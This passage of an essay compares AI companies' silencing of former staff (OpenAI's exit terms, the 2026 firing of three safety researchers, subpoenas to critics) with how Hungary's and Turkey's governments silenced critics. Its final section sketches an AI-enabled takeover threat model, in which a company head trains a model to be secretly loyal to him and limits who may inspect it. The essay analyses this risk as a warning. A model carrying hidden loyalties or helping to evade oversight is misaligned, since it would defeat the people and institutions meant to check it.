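Hilton is the only one of the four whose position changed with the release, and his case proves little because he was also responding to the scandal. Hardly any reporters were asking former employees about their contracts before 17 May, but many were afterwards, and a critic could then expect a large audience. Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, raise a similar problem with studying state laws on NDAs, since journalists may also have tried harder to gather information after those laws passed.

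OpenAI's staff also had more to criticise, because the company had just disbanded its superalignment team. Some of the later critics would surely have objected even if their contracts had not changed.

A better test would compare people who left before 2019 with those who left later. Both groups signed non-disparagement terms, but only the later group had equity that OpenAI could threaten. If that threat kept people quiet, the earlier group should have been more critical than the later one before May 2024, and the gap should have shrunk afterwards. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and it would be rough because the groups are small and people who left before 2019 knew a very different organisation.

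### Pressures that do not depend on the clause

A former employee who had signed the agreement commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, as far as they could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They still felt that they and many other researchers had held back criticism of AI companies from all but a few trusted people. They listed the forces they thought mattered most:

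- Confidentiality agreements already cover anything a person observed inside the company.
- Companies have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate on research, enforce secrecy more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for her friends who still work there.
- Many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

OpenAI withdrew the clause but kept its informal power over former employees. That power may matter most to people who leave for an outside safety organisation. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to examine its models has a professional reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of what she signed when she left.

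Former employees may also stay quiet because they want their shares to rise in value, but this seems a much weaker reason than the threat of a clawback. A 10% risk of losing all her equity costs a former employee as much, on average, as a 10% fall in the company's value, and few critics could expect to cause such a fall. Loyalty to former colleagues, and to a project she once believed in, probably restrains her more than concern for the share price.

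Current employees have more to fear, because the company can fire them. If an employee with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years is fired after one year, she keeps the $500,000 that has vested and loses the other $1.5 million. The company needs no clawback, because the rest had not yet vested.

A company can also decide what its researchers publish. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people inside OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

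### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups OpenAI had let examine the incident. Wang helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

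OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader made the same point in an internal memo. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has obvious reasons to protect.

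The researchers, whose cases differ, replied in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still working out its policies, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

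Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Balesni, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

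OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She agreed, but said the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, and says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

Neither account is easy to check. OpenAI told the public what kind of rule the three had broken, but not what they had done. An employer may have good legal reasons to keep such details private, but it would also do so if the stated reason were a pretext. The researchers gave more detail, but they chose what to include. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor, but outsiders can't confirm that.

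Koch and his co-authors point out that Sam Altman had called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea less than three weeks before the firings. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can want to give evaluators access and still fire people who break its rules for dealing with them. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment to NPR.

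The firings could frighten other employees even if OpenAI's account is true. If they don't know what Korbak did wrong, they may avoid outside evaluators altogether to be safe. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such groups, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. The claim that people still at OpenAI are afraid comes mainly from the three, who have an interest in making it, although they presumably still have friends there.

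Equity and exit terms do not seem to have played any part. Neither the researchers' letter nor the news reports about the firings mention them. According to ABC News, Balesni wrote on X that he thought OpenAI had dismissed the researchers because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Under the old clause, that statement could have put his vested equity at risk. About a week after they were fired, all three were criticising the company under their own names.

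### An executive's dismissal and the subpoenas to nonprofits

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not say whom she meant. The senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had also raised concerns. The company denies that the firing was connected to those concerns, and no public evidence settles whether it was.

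OpenAI has also put legal pressure on critics who never worked there. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of those nonprofits, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the company had asked for the names of journalists and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

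Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind such groups. A company sued by a competitor can reasonably ask whether that competitor is paying the company's critics, but this does not clearly explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. The request to the Midas Project might also worry a former employee who had spoken to the group in confidence, even if OpenAI had released them from every promise not to criticise it.

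### Staff who criticised their companies openly

None of these pressures silenced everyone. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his resignation letter on X drew more than 100 million views within days, and credits him with helping to bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. One House Democrat told Axios that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

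The speaker of the New York City Council asked Jacob Coxon to testify in October and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Sofia Liguori criticised Google that month, even though her contract forbade it.

Some employees have spoken out without resigning. During the dispute over the subpoenas, Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote on X that he might be risking his whole career by speaking, and then said "this doesn't seem great". In July 2026 more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Staff too frightened to discuss safety seem unlikely to have signed in such numbers.

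Signing the letter was fairly safe, though, because each person was one of hundreds and some executives at the same companies were also calling for a slowdown. Naming a particular manager or a failed test is riskier. When Axios reported in November on staff who feared their companies' unreleased models, it relied largely on anonymous sources.

Coxon may not be typical either. People who resign publicly are the most willing to accept the consequences, and nobody knows how many others left quietly with similar views. He still had a duty of confidentiality, so he was freer to describe where he thought the technology was heading than to publish evidence from inside the company.

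### How large is the contracts' own effect?

The clause probably changed nothing for most former employees, who did not intend to criticise their old company in public and did not do so after it released them from it. The contracts could matter only to the minority who had something to say, could say it without revealing secrets, and would have accepted the other consequences of speaking out.

Suppose 30 of OpenAI's roughly 500 former employees were in that position. If the clause worked about as well as the noncompete in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, it would have silenced eight to ten of them. This is only a guess at the scale, because 30 is an invented number and changing jobs is a different decision from criticising an employer. A threat to most of a person's wealth might have silenced many more. The threat had little effect on some people, such as the former employee who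 never thought about financial penalties.

Eight or ten people would be a small share of those who had left OpenAI but could be a large share of its potential critics. Few people run an AI company's safety teams or sit in the meetings where its leaders decide whether to release a model, and those who do tend to have the most equity. If the clause kept even one of them silent, the public may have lost more than if it had silenced a hundred junior engineers.

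The effect may also vary a lot between companies. In the Glassdoor study, ratings fell mostly at employers whose ratings were already low, according to the Upjohn Institute, as one would expect if their workers had the most to complain about. An AI company that is careless about safety could gain a great deal from silencing its former staff, while a careful one gains little. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell the two apart.

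## How far does the comparison with governments that silence critics hold?

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. OpenAI is not a state, so its exit papers could not have been backsliding in this sense. The comparison has to be about whether AI companies have kept critics quiet by the same methods as backsliding governments, with similar effects on the people who might hold their leaders to account.

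The most relevant form of backsliding is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, using new laws, referendums, and courts or legislatures that his supporters control. Since he won an election, he can present each change as the will of the voters. Cruder methods have become rarer. Bermeo counts five elected leaders who suspended their constitutions outright in the 1990s, but only one between 2000 and 2013.

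### How Hungary and Turkey silenced critics

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won Hungary's 2010 election with 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament, which let it rewrite the constitution without any other party's support. Hungary is the main example in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the legal scholar Scheppele, who uses the term for leaders who win elections and then use lawful reforms to dismantle the limits on their power.

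Orbán's government pressured the press mostly through money. It was the country's largest advertiser, and up to 90% of state advertising revenue went to outlets that supported Fidesz, according to a study cited in ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026). Critical outlets had to survive without that income. Those that ran short of money became cheap to buy, and the government's allies often bought them. Fidesz's media empire eventually covered around 80% of the market. Hungary fell from 23rd in the world for press freedom when Orbán returned to power to 68th in 2025.

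The government could also use regulators. Fidesz had nominated every member of the council that supervised broadcasters. In September 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a critical station in Budapest, citing faults in its paperwork. A court upheld the decision in February 2021, and Klubrádió had to give up its frequency and move online.

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who has led Turkey since 2003, relied more on lawsuits and on pressure on media owners through their other businesses. Bermeo describes a series of defamation laws that the state and Erdoğan himself used widely against critics. Many Turkish media outlets belong to holding companies that also depend on government contracts, so an owner who lets journalists criticise the government can lose a contract for a road or a power plant. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013, owners fired more than eighty journalists.

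Turkey also has a well-known case of selective tax enforcement. In 2009 the tax authorities fined Doğan, then the country's largest media group, about $2.5 billion after its newspapers had covered a corruption case that embarrassed the ruling party. Doğan sold two of its newspapers in 2011, and in 2018 it sold most of its remaining media to a company friendly to Erdoğan.

The Hungarian and Turkish governments did not have to ban criticism outright. Hungarians could still find critical websites, and a Turkish editor who dropped a story could tell himself he had done so for business reasons.

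### Why the people who know most matter most

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) offers a theory of why many modern rulers work this way. In the model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small, informed elite can tell which, but the public can't, and it would overthrow a ruler it knew to be incompetent. An incompetent ruler therefore has to stop the elite from telling the public. He can buy their silence or censor them, but both cost money he could have spent on raising living standards. He can also use propaganda to blame his failures on something else.

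This works only if the elite is small enough to silence and the public doesn't notice. Guriev and Treisman looked for signs of the second condition in the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people in each of more than 120 countries. Where the press was free, people with and without higher education were equally likely to say so. Where it was less free, people without higher education were up to almost 8 percentage points more likely to believe that the media had a lot of freedom. The gap is modest, but a university degree is only a rough measure of inside knowledge.

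The model fits an AI company quite well. The company's leaders may be careful or reckless, its staff can tell which better than outsiders can, and regulators or customers might act if they knew. The main difference is that AI researchers often disagree about whether their leaders are reckless, whereas the elite in the model knows the truth.

Another difference is that a ruler has to pay for silence, which limits how much he can buy. In Peru, President Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations millions of dollars in bribes. OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they had already earned, so their silence cost the company almost nothing, and it had no financial reason to ask only those who knew something damaging. Anthropic, however, paid Neel Nanda new money for his non-disparagement promise.

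### Lawful form and money in place of force

When an aide suggested sending death threats to a Peruvian television owner, Montesinos refused, recalling the trouble Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet had brought on himself. Instead, he stripped the owner of his citizenship, and the owner lost control of his station under rules against foreign ownership of the media.

OpenAI's exit terms also combined rules that look ordinary by themselves. Companies commonly ask for a general release, keep settlement terms confidential and control who may sell their shares. Together, these rules let OpenAI put most of a person's wealth at risk if she criticised it. Scheppele similarly argues that constitutional rules that work well enough in one democracy can become toxic when combined with other rules.

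The two are therefore close in form, with the important exception that Orbán could change laws that got in his way. OpenAI was subject to laws that others had written, and its release agreement may have broken several of them.

The use of money to punish critics is an even closer match. According to Scheppele, the new autocrats punish opponents through economic measures that "might easily be confused with bad luck in free markets". People lose their jobs, their benefits or the lease on their offices. The targets know what is happening, but they have little to sue over because most courts don't recognise a right to a government contract or a steady income.

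OpenAI's threat to exclude people from tender offers worked in much the same way. The company could have said that a critic did not meet its eligibility rules, and she would have found it hard to prove that her criticism was the reason. Threatening to cancel vested units was cruder, because a cancellation would clearly have been deliberate. When a departing employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI switched from that threat to the subtler one of exclusion from tender offers.

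The comparison fits Google DeepMind's London clause less closely, because a critic risked an ordinary lawsuit for breach of contract. Google would have had to name the promise she had broken and argue its case before a judge.

### Rare penalties and hidden restraints

Modern autocrats punish people less often than their predecessors did. Guriev and Treisman studied rulers who took office in undemocratic countries and lasted at least five years. They found that 62% of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. Cuba's Raúl Castro held dissidents for a few days at a time, while his brother Fidel had jailed some for more than a decade.

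The comparison is weaker than it first appears because OpenAI apparently relied on the threat alone and never cancelled anyone's units. Backsliding governments still punish people often enough for others to notice. Besides the journalists who lost their jobs in 2013, Turkey removed more than 3,000 judges within six months of passing a law on judicial appointments in 2014. A Turkish columnist who kept quiet could name colleagues who had been punished for speaking out, while an OpenAI employee could judge the threat only from the wording of her papers and an email or two.

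Meta is closer to the government pattern here. It took one former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to arbitration over her memoir, and the case received worldwide attention. Anyone else at Meta who had signed a similar agreement could see that the same might happen to them.

OpenAI's agreements and Anthropic's early ones closely resemble government censorship in keeping the restraint secret, and the secrecy itself does harm. An informational autocrat hides censorship because people who know about it stop trusting what they read. A secret contract can mislead outsiders in the same way, as an example with invented numbers shows.

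Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company is reckless. If it is reckless, there is a 60% chance that a former employee will say so publicly, and if it isn't, nobody will. If no one has spoken after a few years, outsiders should lower their estimate to about 9%. But if a contract has cut the chance of a warning from 60% to 10%, silence is almost worthless as evidence, and the correct estimate is about 18%. Outsiders who don't know about the contract will still lower their estimate to 9%, about half what it should be.

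People who know about the contract still miss the warning, but they no longer take its absence as good news. Publishing the terms therefore undoes part of the damage, even if every promise stays in force. A company with ordinary motives could also easily agree to publish them.

### Early terms and lost information

Governments that weaken democracy step by step have an advantage over those that do it at once, because people who might have resisted the changes have lost the means to do so by the time the changes matter. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on sixteen cases to argue that incremental abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition. Bermeo adds that changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries can seem too arcane to provoke street protests.

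AI companies resemble these governments, but only loosely. OpenAI's staff accepted the condition when they received their equity, long before most of them had anything to criticise, and DeepMind's London staff promised silence to be hired. Each OpenAI employee also learned the full terms on leaving and had to keep them secret, so employees had no obvious moment to object together.

An elected leader who takes control of a court removes a check on power that citizens already had, whereas a company that writes a restrictive contract for its first employees removes no existing check. OpenAI's case is slightly different because it had promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and it added the threat to equity only in 2019, at least two years after it began using non-disparagement terms. That is still a short period on which to base a claim of gradual erosion, and nobody has shown that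 OpenAI planned to introduce the terms in stages.

Finally, silencing critics keeps information from people who could check the leader. In a democracy, those people are mainly the voters. For an AI company, they are its board, investors, regulators and the wider public. Under OpenAI's terms, former employees could take their criticism to government agencies, but not safely to journalists, customers or possible recruits.

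The comparison holds well for the public but much less well for regulators. In Hungary, by contrast, a journalist who complained to the media council was complaining to people Fidesz had nominated.

The amount of information lost is also uncertain. Hungary's voters got a distorted account of their whole government for years, whereas OpenAI's terms could have silenced only the former employees who had criticisms to make.

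### What a government has that a company lacks

Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian investigative journalist, faced years in prison after Orbán's government accused him of spying for Ukraine. No AI company can imprison a critic. OpenAI could threaten to take a lot of money from Daniel Kokotajlo, but he would have kept his freedom and, most likely, his ability to earn a good living.

Modern autocrats may rarely rely on prison either. *Rights into Structures* (Scheppele, 2025) argues that they consolidate power by attacking checks and balances instead of violating human rights on a mass scale. This strengthens the comparison somewhat, but a government that normally uses money can still use force if money fails. Erdoğan's government, for example, detained tens of thousands of people after a failed coup in 2016. If an AI company's threats fail, it has to ask an arbitrator or a court to enforce its contract,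 and they may refuse.

Employees also consent to their contracts and can leave, whereas Hungarian journalists never agreed to Orbán's media policy. This difference is serious where a person had real alternatives, as Nanda did. It is less serious at OpenAI, where employees agreed to sign a release whose contents the company could decide later. When they joined, they hadn't agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism, at least in the ordinary sense of "agreed".

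OpenAI did not control the press or the courts. Vox could publish OpenAI's documents, the whistleblowers' lawyers could complain to the securities regulator, and a senator could demand answers. Orbán, by contrast, had spent years making sure that comparable institutions in Hungary would not challenge him in this way.

However, a free press is less of a safeguard if nobody will talk to it. In Guriev and Treisman's earlier model, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, buying off the elite and censoring the media are substitutes. A ruler who has bought the silence of everyone who knows the truth has little need to censor newspapers, because they have nothing damaging to print. A company could likewise leave journalists alone if it bound all its former staff to silence. OpenAI didn't quite manage this, because some people refused to sign and others passed documents to Vox.

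Competition between AI companies probably does more to protect critics. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within about two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Todor Markov later moved there too. OpenAI couldn't make a former researcher unemployable, and its rivals might have welcomed someone who thought OpenAI was careless. A Turkish journalist fired for criticising Erdoğan, however, would have found that many other media owners also depended on his government.

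Competition between AI companies protects a critic's career better than her freedom to criticise. A rival company can replace her salary, but it can't release her from a promise she made to her old employer. It also has its own reasons to keep her quiet, such as avoiding a public fight or having similar problems itself.

### Ordinary clauses and the question of intent

Non-disparagement agreements are common across the economy, and many firms that use them have no ambition to escape public control. Such a clause is therefore not in itself a sign of autocratic intent.

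Political scientists face a similar problem. Bermeo points out that healthy democracies routinely change their laws on elections, the media and associations, and that it is often hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. Scheppele suggests looking for a "concerted and sustained attack on institutions whose job it is to check" the leader. A single new law or contract clause doesn't meet that test.

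An AI company might come closer to meeting that standard if, over several years, it silenced former staff, ignored internal warnings, punished employees who spoke to evaluators and weakened its own board. OpenAI's critics would say that some of this has happened, pointing to the safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 and its subpoenas to nonprofits. OpenAI gives other explanations for both. It has also published a whistleblowing policy and let outside evaluators investigate one of its worst incidents, which a company trying to hide everything would be unlikely to do. The public evidence doesn't establish a concerted attack.

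Intent matters less for deciding whether to limit the clauses, because an old template that nobody at the company has thought about can keep a frightened engineer as quiet as a deliberate plan can. But intent matters a great deal for the claim that a company's leaders are behaving like Orbán, and people who make that claim need more evidence than the contracts can provide.

### A week and sixteen years

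OpenAI's exit terms stayed secret for about five years, and the company dropped them less than a week after they became public. Orbán's methods were widely known for most of his sixteen years in power, and he won three more elections even though journalists, scholars and European officials had described those methods in detail.

The speed of OpenAI's reversal is the strongest evidence against the comparison. Its leaders depended on staff who could leave, and they had no friendly media group to tell those staff that the story was false. But the reversal does fit one part of Guriev and Treisman's theory, which is that methods that depend on concealment can backfire when exposed. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in a journalist's killing set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

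The restraint was also much easier to undo at OpenAI than in Hungary. OpenAI released most of its former staff with a memo. Orbán lost power in April 2026, and within two weeks the police dropped the case against Panyi, who had left for Poland and has since returned. But the new government had to suspend news programmes on public television and radio, replace much of the management and redesign the media council, according to ABC News. Many outlets tied to Fidesz have closed or shrunk now that the state no longer funds them. *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie*, an article in the Polish trade publication Press.pl, describes the recovery of Hungary's media as slow.

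### Leaving without being able to speak

The economist Albert Hirschman offers the best reply to the argument that employees can simply leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice").

Exit puts pressure on an organisation but carries little information. A company that loses ten researchers may not know why they left. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its most determined critics. His best-known example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. An AI company that loses its most worried safety researchers to a rival could have the same problem.

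Hirschman then considered organisations whose decisions affect everyone, including people who have left. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, so she has a reason to keep objecting. Her choice is between voice from inside the government and voice from outside, where she may be freer to object because the government can no longer dismiss her.

A safety researcher who fears that her company will build something dangerous is in the same position, because resigning doesn't protect her from it. If she stays and criticises the company in public, it can fire her. If she leaves after signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, she can no longer argue for change from inside the company or criticise it from outside. The public can see that she left but has to guess why.

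OpenAI's terms were more restrictive than exile in one respect. Guriev and Treisman note that informational autocrats encourage opposition activists to emigrate. But an exile can still publish from abroad, and Orbán had little power over what Panyi wrote in Poland. A former employee's promise not to disparage OpenAI would have applied in every country and every later job.

This argument applies only to restraints that outlast the job. Google's new contracts forbid criticism only while a person works there, so she can still criticize the company after she leaves. An employer that asks current staff not to attack it in public is asking for fairly ordinary loyalty. One could also defend a lifelong promise on the ground that the employee could have refused it, as Kokotajlo did, but then leaving protects her freedom to speak only if she can afford to lose whatever the company has made conditional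 on her silence.

### If one project had no serious rival

Most of the safeguards described so far come from outside the company. Rivals offer jobs to its critics, newspapers print what the critics say, and courts can refuse to enforce its contracts. The comparison with governments would become stronger if one AI project gained enough power to weaken these safeguards.

If one company's models became so much better than anyone else's that no rival could offer researchers comparable work or pay, leaving would mean giving up a career in frontier AI research. The company would also have less reason to fear a staff revolt like the one that helped end OpenAI's terms, particularly if AI systems could do much of its researchers' work. It could insist on a lifelong non-disparagement clause and lose few of the people it needed.

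In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why those researchers matter. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, from soldiers to civil servants, and any of them could refuse or raise the alarm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems able to replace these people could remove that check. The same could happen inside an AI company. Today, a leader who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would need engineers to help, or at least not to notice. If AI systems did most of the development, far fewer people would be able to object.

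If there were fewer insiders, each person's silence would do more harm. Suppose everyone who knows about a dangerous plan has the same small chance of speaking publicly, and each decides independently. The table uses invented percentages to show the chance that at least one of them speaks, first without a gagging contract and then with one that halves each person's chance of speaking.

| People who know | Each has a 3% chance of speaking | Each has a 1.5% chance of speaking |
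|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |

With a hundred insiders, the public would probably hear about the plan despite the contract. The public probably wouldn't hear about it from only five, even without the contract, and the contract would halve the chance. This agrees with Guriev and Treisman's theory, in which manipulation works only while the informed elite is small. Real people don't decide independently, since one person's courage or punishment affects the others, but the basic pattern should still hold.

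A contract would not stop an insider from refusing to take part in a plot to seize power, and it could not lawfully stop her from reporting the plot, which would certainly be a crime. But the early signs might all be legal. A chief executive could reduce the number of people allowed to inspect a model, move sceptics to other work, or train the model to give his instructions unusual weight. An employee who noticed this might have no crime to report, only a judgement about where it was leading, and a non-disparagement agreement covers statements of that kind.

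An AI company could influence the press without buying newspapers. In Turkey, newspaper owners became cautious because their other businesses earned money from the government. News publishers already earn money by licensing their articles to AI companies. Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced such a deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published the leaked exit documents. There is no sign that the deal softened Vox's reporting, and several AI companies compete for such licences. A publisher that depended on a single AI company for much of its income would have more reason to be cautious.

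Courts would be harder to influence, but private arbitration already keeps many disputes out of court. A close partnership with a government could matter more. If a state came to treat the leading AI project as vital to national security, it might classify much of the project's work, and an employee who revealed classified information could go to prison. For the people who knew most, the threat of prison would largely remove the clearest difference between a company and a government.

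No AI company is in this position today. The largest ones compete for staff, and newspapers and legislators criticise them freely. Voters removed Orbán even though about 80% of the media market was on his side. The public has no vote on who runs an AI company, so it would have to rely on a government willing to act against the company and on insiders willing to tell that government what they had seen.
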